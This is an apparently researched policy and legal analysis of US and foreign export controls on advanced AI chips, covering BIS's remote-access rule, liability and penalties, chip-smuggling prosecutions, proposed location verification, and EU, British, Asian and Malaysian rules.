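The data center might not hear of the purchase for weeks. Since the control depends on knowledge, the data center is probably not in violation during that time unless it ignored obvious signs, such as a press announcement. Once it knows, it should cut the tenant to 757 chips or suspend the service until BIS decides. Either step would breach the contract unless the contract allows it, which is a good reason to include that right and to require tenants to report changes of ownership. One could also argue that no license is needed, because the data center has transferred nothing and someone else's purchase of shares is hard to describe as a transfer of chips. BIS would have to base its answer on the statute.

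### Whether export law can reach a service

The rule restricts what the owner may use the chip for but does not control the rental service itself. This lets BIS keep its 2009 position that supplying computing capacity is not an export. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley concludes that BIS has materially narrowed that position without entirely overturning it.

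BIS had to take this route because of the Export Control Reform Act. The act lets the President control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items by anyone. For services, the President may restrict only the activities of Americans, and only in certain areas, such as missiles, chemical weapons and foreign military intelligence. The provisions on services therefore don't cover a Japanese company that rents chips to a Chinese one for ordinary AI training. The act doesn't mention renting out computing power.

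The act expressly allows controls on end uses. When an exporter ships chips to Osaka knowing that a company in Shenzhen will use them remotely, the transaction involves an export, an item and a use that BIS has found to threaten national security. The act seems to support a license requirement there, and BIS has imposed the same kind of requirement on chips for supercomputers since 2022.

The argument is weaker when the data center already has the chips. An in-country transfer does not require a chip to move, but BIS must show that taking on a Chinese customer changes the chip's end use or end user. The data center can reply that it is still the user and still uses the chips to rent out capacity. BIS can reply that training models for a Chinese company is a different use from training them for a Japanese one. Both readings are reasonable. BIS's is closer to the purpose of the act, but it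 would also let the agency treat renting an exported machine to almost any new customer as a transfer.

The argument is weakest for services that began before the rule and have not changed since. If neither the use nor the user has changed, it is hard to find a transfer that could need a license. This may be why BIS tells operators to obtain a license within 90 days or "face future export restrictions", but does not call continued service a violation. BIS can impose such restrictions without proving a violation, because it can put a company on the Entity List for acting against US security interests.

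In practice, the rule binds a foreign owner through the threat of losing future supplies. Suppose a Japanese company bought 2,000 H100s in 2024, when sales to Japan needed no license, and made no promise to BIS about its customers. The company has no assets in America for a court to seize, but it will need new chips in a few years, and probably spare parts, software updates and technical help sooner. BIS can cut off all of these. The threat means little to an operator that plans to switch to Chinese chips or run its H100s until they wear out.

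Foreign governments may also object. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying turbines built with American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. The British and French governments ordered companies to deliver anyway, and the administration dropped the controls that November. BIS has more leverage today because no one else makes chips as good as Nvidia's in large numbers, but the claim that American law still applies to an item in another country is as contentious as it was then.

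Opponents of the rule can also argue that Congress would hardly need the Remote Access Security Act if BIS already had the power the bill would grant. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said in January that the bill "makes it clear" that cloud compute falls under export law, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. House passes bill to stop Chinese companies*. IAPS, which supports the bill, says BIS does not read its existing powers as covering cloud services. But the bill is weaker evidence than it seems, because it would let BIS control the service directly, including in the United States, which § 744.24 does not do. Courts also tend to give little weight to bills that Congress has not passed, and a company may not be able to get a court to consider the question at all.

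A 2026 dispute over AI models shows why the difference between an item and a service matters. The Commerce Secretary told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a license to export its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to foreign nationals anywhere. IAPS points out that the letter did not make clear whether letting someone use a model over the internet, without sending the weights, counted as an export. It would not count under the reasoning in BIS's 2014 opinion, because the user receives only the output. Anthropic shut off access anyway. A company that depends on an agency's goodwill may comply with a doubtful reading of the law, leaving that reading untested in court.

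### Whether earlier rentals were legal

The November rule also contains statements about data centers that served Chinese companies before it took effect. The law firm Morrison Foerster told clients that these assertions are "significant but contestable". If earlier rentals were already unlawful, operators and their suppliers could face penalties for deals they had thought were legal.

BIS calls the new control a logical extension of existing ones, and describes the older ownership test as covering exports of advanced chips "for" Chinese-owned companies. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the test as applying to such companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a sale to a Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia clearly needed a license. It is less clear whether a sale to an independent data center that planned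 to rent the chips to a Chinese company also needed one, and the answer could depend on how "for" is read.

BIS would have its best case with a long contract for dedicated machines. If a Chinese company picks the chips, pays for them in advance and has sole use of them for seven years, it looks much like the real buyer. The EAR define an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" an item. The tenant uses the chips but never receives them, so even then BIS would have to stretch the definition. Its argument would be stronger if the tenant could also enter the building, remove the servers or take ownership at the end.

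BIS's earlier guidance weighs against its position on ordinary rentals. In 2009 it told companies that they did not need to ask about a customer's nationality, and in 2014 it repeated the underlying position. In May 2025 it singled out rentals connected with weapons or military intelligence, which would have been unnecessary if all large rentals to Chinese companies already needed a license. Wiley states that, before November, US export controls did not bar data centers from providing this kind of remote access. BIS's 90-day period also makes more sense as time to adapt to a new requirement than as a temporary pardon for violating an old one.

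### Supporters and critics

Supporters say it makes no sense to deny a company a chip but let it use the same chip over the internet. In a statement issued by Senator McCormick's office (2025), Wyden said foreign countries should not be able to get around export bans by logging in to a server. Lawler has called rentals the "weakest link" in the controls. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed the November rule as an important step toward closing a gap that China had exploited for years.

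If rented chips provide a third of China's AI compute, a ban on sales that ignores them misses a large part of the problem. But renting a chip gives the user less control than owning one. Renters cannot put the chip in a weapon or take it apart to see how it works, and they can lose access overnight, whereas an owner can keep using a chip for years whatever the US government does.

Critics see that last difference as a reason to wait. Tan reports their argument that the United States can cut off China's rented capacity only once, and should save the threat for a crisis or a negotiation. China might also retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting rare earths after the United States extended its controls to the subsidiaries of listed companies. The argument about timing works only if China would still depend on rented American chips when the crisis came. China is trying hard to replace those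 chips, so the threat may lose value each year it goes unused.

Much of the industry's objection is about cost. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that cloud companies built their compliance systems on the assumption that renting is not exporting. They now have to trace the ownership of customers who may be hiding it behind shell companies, and foreign operators have to do so under another country's law. Nvidia argues that broad access keeps foreign developers using American technology. Critics add that data centers in Southeast Asia could turn to Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork. That seems unlikely on a large scale soon, because Chinese manufacturers have few chips to spare for export.

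An older analysis, CSET's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, advised against controlling Chinese companies' cloud access because it did not appear feasible under the export rules of the time. BIS has since found a way to do it for data centers abroad. But § 744.24 does not appear to stop an American data center from renting 10,000 B200s to a company in Shenzhen, because sending chips from Oregon to a data center in Virginia is neither an export nor an in-country transfer, which has to take place in a foreign country. Tan adds that selling chips inside the United States is not an export even if the buyer is the subsidiary of a foreign company.

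Tan suggests that Chinese companies have probably preferred data centers in other countries until now because American intelligence agencies can monitor them more easily in the United States. The November rule may persuade some of them to accept that risk and rent chips in American data centers. American officials could then learn more about what Chinese developers are training, and American cloud companies would earn the rental income, but the developers would still have use of the chips. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS block this access too.

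## Who is liable for an export violation, and how violations are found

An accelerator often passes through half a dozen companies between the factory and the data center. If it ends up in China without a license, the US government can pursue any of them, as well as their employees, shipping agents and banks. It can fine some of them without proving they knew anything was wrong, but to send someone to prison, it has to prove they broke the law on purpose.

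### Liability along the supply chain

BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, Part 764 of the EAR, lists the violations. The first is taking part in a transaction that the regulations prohibit. That provision doesn't mention state of mind, so an honest mistake is no defense to a civil penalty. Another provision covers anyone who causes, aids, permits or approves a violation.

BIS also applies strict liability to anyone who aids a violation, even unknowingly. FedEx, which had paid a penalty over packages it carried, argued in court that nobody can aid a violation without knowing about it. In *Federal Express v. Department of Commerce* (2022), a federal appeals court ruled for the government. The court decided only that BIS had not plainly exceeded its powers, a standard the government can easily meet, but freight companies have been subject to BIS's reading since then.

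If nobody supplying the chips knew about the Chinese tenants, nobody needed a license under § 744.24, the control on remote access, so a freight agent cannot have aided a violation of that section.

Criminal liability requires willfulness. Courts generally take this to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it broke. Prosecutors usually prove willfulness with the defendant's private messages and false paperwork.

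| Who | Typical violation | Must BIS prove knowledge to impose a fine? |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker or server builder | Shipping to China without a license | No |
| Distributor | Unlicensed reexport to China | No |
| Freight agent | Carrying the shipment, which BIS treats as aiding | No, on BIS's reading |
| Data-center owner | Renting significant compute to Chinese companies without a license | Yes |
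| US employee abroad | Supporting certain weapons or military-intelligence uses | Yes |
| Lender | Financing chips that someone exported unlawfully | Yes |

The rule for US employees applies wherever they work and wherever the chips came from. According to BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), an American engineer at a Malaysian data center may need a license to help train a model for a company headquartered in China if the engineer knows the model is for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

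### Chips that someone else exported unlawfully

General Prohibition Ten of the EAR extends liability to people who had no part in the original violation. No one, including a foreign company, may buy, sell, store, use, finance or service an item if they know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it.

Even an honest buyer can violate this prohibition. A data center in Malaysia might buy 400 second-hand H100s and learn a year later that an earlier owner had obtained them in breach of US law. The purchase would not violate the prohibition, but continuing to run the chips after finding out would. The data center could ask BIS for permission to keep using them, or send them to the United States, which only requires notifying BIS's enforcement office. Similarly, a bank that holds the chips as collateral and knows about the violation needs BIS's permission to sell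 them to recover its loan.

BIS can establish a company's knowledge of a violation by making an announcement. In May 2025 it told industry that certain Huawei Ascend chips had probably been designed or made in breach of US controls. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes this as attributing BIS's knowledge to everyone else. A company in Europe that installs those chips after the announcement can hardly claim ignorance. This is a very broad idea of knowledge, because the announcement concerns a product line and the company may know nothing about how its own chips were made.

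### Penalties and voluntary disclosure

BIS's *Penalties* gives the civil maximum as $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Twice the value is the larger amount for any sale above $187,237, and a single server with eight advanced accelerators usually costs more than that. BIS normally adjusts the $374,474 figure for inflation each January, but it did not in 2026 because a government shutdown had interrupted the price data, as Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* explains. The criminal maximum is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation.

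In 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay $252 million for exports to a company on the Entity List. A BIS official named Peters called this the statutory maximum, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. The maximum is twice the value of the transaction, which implies that the exports were worth about $126 million. Peters also argued that the maximum is too low, and a simple calculation supports this. If a reseller's profit is half the sale price, the expected fine exceeds the profit only when the chance of getting caught is above one in four.

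A denial order can hurt a company more than a fine. It bars the company from any transaction subject to the EAR and bars everyone else from dealing with it in such transactions. A cloud provider that runs on Nvidia hardware could go out of business as a result. If BIS needs to prevent an imminent violation, it can issue a temporary order for up to 180 days without first hearing from the company, and can then renew it. After a criminal conviction, the Commerce Secretary can deny export privileges for up to ten years.

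A company that reports its own violation can expect a smaller penalty. BIS's guidelines set these ranges as a starting point, worked out here for an unlawful sale worth $10 million:

| | Company disclosed the violation | Company did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | Up to $5 million | Up to $10 million |
| Egregious case | Up to $10 million | Up to $20 million |

Other factors can then change the penalty amount. BIS also warns that companies refusing to settle may face more charges and a higher penalty than BIS first proposed.

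To earn the reduction, the company has to disclose the violation before the government has learned of it from another source and opened an inquiry. It then has 180 days to submit a full account, and BIS recommends that it review the previous five years. If a company finds a significant violation and decides not to disclose it, BIS treats that decision as an aggravating factor.

A company that discloses a possible violation still risks prosecution, because BIS can refer the case to the Justice Department. Disclosure also shows that the company knows a violation may have occurred, so General Prohibition Ten applies and the company needs permission before it can repair or update the chips in question.

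### When a warning sign becomes knowledge

BIS's May 2025 guidance added eleven red flags for advanced chips to its older, general list. Several suggest that the customer may not be real, such as having almost no online presence or using the address of a law office or shipping company. Another is a data center that can't confirm it has enough power, cooling and space for the servers it has ordered. Others concern possible ties to China, such as when a seller cannot find out where the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered, or when a cloud company will not affirm that its users are headquartered outside China.

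Some of these red flags are very broad. The first, a customer that received no advanced chips before October 2022, describes most cloud companies founded since ChatGPT, so one flag proves little. But a seller that ships without finding a good explanation for a flag risks, in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security, "having had 'knowledge'" of the violation.

Suppose a distributor receives an order for 200 servers from a company that registered in 2023 and uses a virtual office. The distributor asks who owns the company and gets no answer. It asks the data center about power and learns there is enough for only 20 servers. It ships all 200 anyway, and they turn up in Shenzhen. BIS could reasonably infer that the distributor was aware of a high probability of diversion, even if the distributor says that it never knew where the servers were going and that many start-ups are badly organized.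 Not asking would have been no safer, because BIS treats deliberate avoidance of bad news as an aggravating factor. BIS can also attribute what one salesperson knew to the whole company.

The law firm Hughes Hubbard expects more cases of this kind. Its *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* interprets the May 2025 documents as preparation for them.

The BIS guidance asked sellers to look harder at data centers with more than 10 megawatts of capacity for advanced chips, but that threshold is out of date. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and its share of the cooling, 10 megawatts is enough for about 7,000 chips. The limit for Chinese tenants under § 744.24 is now 757. A seller that asks about Chinese tenants only above 10 megawatts will miss data centers far above the legal limit.

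### Cadence and the Nvidia smuggling cases

Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. It had made about $45 million in sales to China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university that builds supercomputers and has been on the Entity List since 2015. According to the government, employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew that a customer trading under another name was the university. Cadence paid a little over $140 million in total, after the agencies credited some payments against each other. BIS's penalty was $95 million.

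Cadence is a large American company with assets to seize and a reputation to protect, but most of the people charged with diverting Nvidia chips ran small trading companies. In August 2025, federal prosecutors in California charged two people over shipments of H100s and other chips. In November, prosecutors in Florida charged four more, alleging that they had sent 400 A100s to China and tried to send H100s and H200s.

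In a Texas case, Alan Hao Hsu and Hsu's company, Hao Global, had already pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Prosecutors said the defendants and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

The largest case is *United States v. Liaw*, in New York, which concerns servers built by the American company Super Micro. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) values the scheme at $2.5 billion. Prosecutors brought the first charges in March 2026 and added a fourth defendant on 8 December.

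| Defendant | Role | Position on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan Liaw | Co-founder of Super Micro | Denies the charges; awaiting trial |
| Ruei-Tsang Chang | Former sales manager | Charged; a fugitive |
| Ting-Wei Sun | Contractor | Pleaded guilty |
| Shuwei Shao | Chinese executive | Charged; a fugitive |

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that the other three face the same three conspiracy charges, and puts the number of servers above 1,000. Sun's plea may give prosecutors a witness, but it proves nothing against Liaw, and no jury has yet heard the case. Prosecutors have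 not charged Super Micro.

Lenders need to pay attention because someone who finances a diversion can face the same conspiracy charges as the person who arranges the freight. Prosecutors allege that Shao financed the purchase of servers and coordinated their shipment to China (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*).

### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

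The December indictment also connected the case to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the defendants diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, including some with ties to the Chinese military. Oreskovic believes this is the first time U.S. law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling. Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants.

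EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives the government's timeline of the investigation, which began before the charges. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents and local police inspected a site in Singapore. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side of the case. Singapore has its own prosecutions over diverted servers.

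These dates matter for Nvidia because General Prohibition Ten forbids a company to keep selling after it learns of a diversion. A company that sells to a Singapore customer with no reason for suspicion is in a very different legal position. According to the government's timeline, Nvidia stopped selling within weeks of the request for records. House Democrats have asked the Commerce Department whether Nvidia contacted the investigators and whether anyone halted the inquiry. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of taking part in the scheme.

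Huang's personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive has made the question of what Nvidia knew harder to dismiss. Some US officials suspect the executive of ties to Chinese intelligence, which Huang disputes. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, Huang admitted continuing the relationship after Nvidia had cut Megaspeed off.

*Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang also told the senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said that Nvidia had complied with the controls and that diversion probably happened with its "customer's customer's customer". That is plausible, since Nvidia sells many of its chips to server builders, which sell to distributors and data centers. It is less of an excuse for a customer as large as Megaspeed, which Nvidia dealt with closely enough to put on a list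 of its own. The committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, to use if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### How many chips get through

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They relied mainly on press reports and other public evidence, and had to judge how much of the trade that evidence misses.

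The *Financial Times* concluded in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had entered China in the three months after Washington restricted the H20. It based this figure on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people in the trade. At $35,000 to $60,000 per chip, that is 17,000 to 29,000 chips, or 70,000 to 115,000 a year at the same pace.

The court cases allow a rough check on Grunewald and Fist's estimates. At about $350,000 for a server with eight accelerators, $2.5 billion would buy some 7,000 servers containing 57,000 chips, though not every server in the scheme necessarily reached China. If a single conspiracy could handle tens of thousands of chips, the bottom of their range looks too low for more recent years. Their median is at least believable, and it is large compared with BIS's upper estimate of 200,000 chips for Huawei's output in 2025.

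BIS is small for the job. In 2025 it had a budget of $191 million and fewer than 600 employees to handle licensing and enforcement for all dual-use items. For 2026, the administration asked for $303 million and Congress provided $235 million, less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. Inspections abroad are slow because an agent has to travel to the site and usually needs the host government's cooperation, and the agent can confirm only where the chips are that day.

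BIS therefore depends heavily on companies to notice diversion and report it. Nvidia has a legal reason to be careful but also a commercial reason to sell, and the government can't easily tell from outside which has more influence on the company's decisions.

### Asking the chip where it is

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would use the hardware itself to help find export violations. It is among the chip measures in the defense bill now before Congress. Cotton has since called Megaspeed "just the tip of the iceberg", according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*.

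Cotton's bill, as introduced, would give exporters 180 days after enactment to ensure that advanced chips, or the products containing them, had a mechanism for verifying their location. Anyone licensed to export them would have to tell BIS promptly after learning that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user or showed signs of tampering. The Commerce Department would also study whether to require further security features.

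The bill does not prescribe a technique. Satellite positioning works badly inside a data center, and its signals are easy to fake. In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), Asher Brass and Onni Aarne proposed measuring delay instead. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the landmark times the round trip. The chip sends no information about the work it is doing.

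Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways, so:

maximum distance in kilometers = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip is supposed to be in Johor, across the strait from Singapore, and a landmark in Singapore gets its signed reply in 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometers away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fiber, and about 17 even by a radio signal traveling in a straight line at the speed of light.

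A slow reply shows much less. If it takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen, or in Johor on a congested network. The method can confirm that a chip is near a landmark but can't prove that it has left. It also requires landmarks close to the declared sites and a chip key that nobody can copy. Because it only places the chip within a circle on a map, it can't distinguish between neighboring buildings or between two sides of a nearby border.

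A failure to respond is the hardest result to interpret, because the chip may have been smuggled, may have broken down, or may have been disconnected by its owner for security. BIS would need a rule for how long a chip may go without responding before the seller has to investigate. A short period would lead investigators to spend their time on broken servers, while a long one would give smugglers more time before an investigation began.

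Sellers would have to install or enable the mechanism, record where each chip belongs and follow up on bad results. This would not necessarily require a new chip, since the H100 and its successors already contain keys for proving their identity. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional location software for data centers, but smugglers would not choose to install it. A mandatory version would work best if chips had to pass a check to receive something their owners wanted, such as software updates or warranty service.

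Nvidia objects to built-in controls mainly on security grounds. In August 2025 it argued that "kill switches" and backdoors would give hackers a permanent weakness to exploit. A timing check needs neither, because a chip can sign a random number without letting anyone read its data or turn it off. But any new code that answers outside messages gives attackers another target. Cotton's text also leaves room for additional mechanisms later, and a foreign customer could reasonably worry about what the next one will do. China has already raised such worries about the H20, and Huawei can use them to sell its own chips.

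Cost is a weaker objection to timing checks than to new hardware, because a landmark is an ordinary server and one can serve many data centers. Most of the expense would come from keeping records and following up on alarms, which honest companies would have to pay for as well as careless ones. However, sellers already have to investigate red flags, and a signed reply from the right region is better evidence than a customer's promise.

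Location verification could have helped in a case like the one prosecutors allege in New York, where servers bought for Southeast Asia were sent on to China. BIS would have had a reason to ask questions as soon as the chips could no longer be verified at their expected location. Location verification would not help with rented capacity, because a chip in Johor responds just as quickly whether the customer using it is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing.

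## Rules outside the United States

US law can apply to a server in Johor, but US agents have no authority to inspect the shipment there. Malaysian customs officers do, under Malaysian law. The US controls therefore work best where other governments have similar rules or are willing to enforce the US ones.

### The Wassenaar deadlock

For decades, the countries that made sensitive technology kept nearly identical control lists. During the Cold War, 17 of them coordinated through a committee called COCOM, which kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, they began negotiating a successor in 1993 and agreed on one in December 1995. The Wassenaar Arrangement now has 42 members, including Russia but not China, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia.

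Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on common lists of conventional weapons and dual-use goods, and each then writes the entries into its own law. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, notes that the lists are politically but not legally binding. They still matter to a government deciding whether to refuse an export license, because it can expect other members to check the same goods.

Adding an entry to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list requires the consent of every member, and Russia has used its veto since 2022, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Members still agree on uncontroversial changes. At their December 2025 meeting, they clarified the entries for parachutes and paragliders and removed some temperature sensors, according to the chair's statement. They have not agreed on an entry that measures AI chips by total processing performance (TPP).

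An older entry covers some AI hardware anyway. It applies to computers that perform more than 70 trillion 64-bit operations per second, weighted by processor type. A server with eight H100s exceeds that limit, according to Nvidia's published figures. A server with eight B300s is much faster at AI work but performs only about 10 trillion, because the B300 has very little 64-bit hardware. The only measure that all 42 members share therefore doesn't cover some of the best AI servers on sale.

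Governments now bypass the Wassenaar veto by agreeing on wording among themselves and adopting it separately. BIS encouraged this with a framework introduced on 6 September 2024, which lets certain goods, such as quantum computers, go without a US license to countries with equivalent controls. CFISS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* describes the framework as an early step toward a new regime. SIPRI reports that a growing number of states, and the EU, have adopted controls outside Wassenaar. The weakness of this method is that each government picks its own date and can pick its own threshold.

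### The EU's limit of 6,000

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) contains a control list that applies directly in every member state, though national authorities issue the licenses. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* added AI chips to the list from 15 November 2025. Entry 3A501.a.16 covers any integrated circuit with a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more, and 4A507 covers computers and circuit assemblies that contain one. The EU uses the American formula for TPP, so a chip reaches this threshold if it performs 750 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second.

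The EU entry is narrower than 3A090 because its limit is higher and it has no density test. Nvidia's A100, at 4,992, and its RTX 4090 gaming card, at 5,285, are above the US limit of 4,800 but below the EU's. The EU entry is also stricter in one respect, since it makes no exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centers.

A drafting error makes the A100's status less certain than it should be. The Commission's example of a chip that meets the limit performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. But 300 × 16 is 4,800, which is the American figure, and the A100 exceeds the example at 312 trillion. The drafters seem to have copied the US example and updated only half of it. The limit in the entry itself should prevail over an example in a technical note, but an exporter of A100s might want the national authority to confirm that in writing. The list also keeps an old entry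 for "neural network integrated circuits" with no performance figure, which could cover far weaker AI chips if read literally.

The EU control covers more destinations than the American one. Exporting a listed item from the EU to any outside country requires authorization, although a general authorization covers most exports to close partners such as Japan and the United States. A German company therefore needs permission from the German authorities to sell H100s to India, a sale that normally needs no license under US law.

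The Commission published the latest list, Delegated Regulation 2026/2288, on 19 November 2026, the day the US remote-access rule took effect. The list came into force a day later. AEB's *Check your material master*, a guide from a trade-software company, says the list expands the range of integrated circuits under 3A501. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) mentions new entries for advanced computing chips and assemblies. Neither source reports a change to the limit of 6,000.

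The Commission's power to add these items is somewhat doubtful. It may update the list to reflect commitments that member states have accepted as members of the international regimes, but Wassenaar had not agreed to control AI chips. To address this, the 2025 regulation records that on 23 May 2025 all the member states told the Commission they had accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". An exporter facing a penalty could argue that a commitment made without Wassenaar's agreement is not a Wassenaar commitment, and that Cyprus, an EU member that does not belong to Wassenaar, cannot have made one. A court would probably be reluctant to overturn a list that every EU government supports.

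EU member states can add their own controls. In July 2026 the Commission published a compilation of national lists, which allows other members to require authorization for the same items (Global Sanctions, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, 2026). Finland's list covers graphics and tensor processors. Exporters can also need authorization for unlisted chips intended for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. In most cases this applies only if the exporter knows of the use or the authorities have informed it, but Flanders and Wallonia require authorization as soon as the exporter has grounds for suspicion (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). A company in Antwerp that suspects such a use for a batch of H20s would therefore have to apply for authorization, even though the H20's TPP is 2,368.

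EU export law, as it stands, generally does not cover renting out access to chips. By its title, the Dual-Use Regulation covers "exports, brokering, technical assistance, transit and transfer". A data center in Frankfurt that rents 10,000 B200s to a company in Shenzhen exports nothing, and it gives technical assistance only if its engineers help with the customer's work. The US rule does apply to that data center.

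### Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Britain kept the EU's older dual-use regulation after Brexit and now amends the list itself. In 2024 it adopted national controls on emerging technology without waiting for Wassenaar. The electronics entry in *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008* begins with chips that work at extremely low temperatures and are useful for quantum computers. EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* says that Britain is replacing those national controls and that the EU's update was meant to align with British and American rules. So the British limit for accelerators is probably close to the EU's, and the old 64-bit entry applies to servers in any case. The most recent amendment, SI 2026/1150, was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), which reproduces the government's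 notice.

The 2024 order requires a license for the export or "transfer by electronic means" of listed goods, software and technology. Emailing a chip design is such a transfer. Letting a customer run a program on a British server is hard to classify as one, because the customer receives only the results.

Japan's trade ministry lists controlled goods under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. In January 2025 it proposed more than a dozen new entries for chips and quantum technology, including advanced chips, and they took effect that May. The timing, within days of the EU governments' declaration, suggests that Japan and the EU worked from the same text, so Japan probably also uses TPP as its measure. Japanese law does not appear to require a license to rent out accelerators, so Tencent's contract for 15,000 B200s in Japan raised a question only under American law.

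South Korea controls "strategic items" under its Foreign Trade Act. The list follows the international regimes, so it covers H100 servers because of their 64-bit speed. It is less clear whether Korea has adopted a TPP limit. Exporters may need a "situational license" for unlisted goods if they have reason to suspect a weapons use. Korea's bigger role is in memory. Its companies make most of the world's HBM, and the US control in 3A090.c already restricts their HBM sales to China.

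Taiwan cannot join Wassenaar for diplomatic reasons, but it bases its list of strategic high-tech commodities on the EU's, so new European entries tend to reach Taiwanese law after a delay. In June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted companies, and Taiwanese suppliers now need a permit to send either company any strategic high-tech commodity. This is perhaps the most useful non-American chip control, because TSMC makes most of the world's accelerators and Taiwan's government has strong reasons of its own to keep technology from China. Korean and Taiwanese export law, like Japan's, has no known counterpart to § 744.24.

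### Malaysia and Singapore

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia announced that anyone who exports or transships high-performance AI chips of US origin, or sends them through the country, needs a permit. It used section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a catch-all for unlisted goods, because AI chips were not yet on its list of strategic items. A company must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping if it knows or reasonably suspects that someone will misuse the chips. The rule does not require a permit to import the chips, install them or rent them out.

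That gap caused trouble when the United States added Malaysia to its own list of license destinations in November 2026. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), so it was unlikely to defy the rules openly. CNA and AsiaOne's article of the same title (2026) both report that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that operators should follow the American rules. But The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Johari was also asking Washington how licensing would work and what the rule meant for data-center services to third parties. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) adds that the ministry planned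 to notify 117 approved data-center projects once it had the official requirements.

The next day a deputy minister told parliament that the government would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs and other enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). By 1 December, Johari had asked the United States which companies were bringing Nvidia's advanced chips into Malaysia. He made the request to prevent transshipment, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (The News International, 2026) quotes the minister's complaint that officials lacked proper records of chip customers.

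The complaint is fair, though Malaysia could also require importers to register. The United States may not have a full list to give. Before November, most chips shipped without a license, many of them directly from Taiwan, and Nvidia's partners and the server makers know more than BIS does about where they went. BIS will know more about newer shipments, but it can share licensing information only if the government decides that this is in the national interest.

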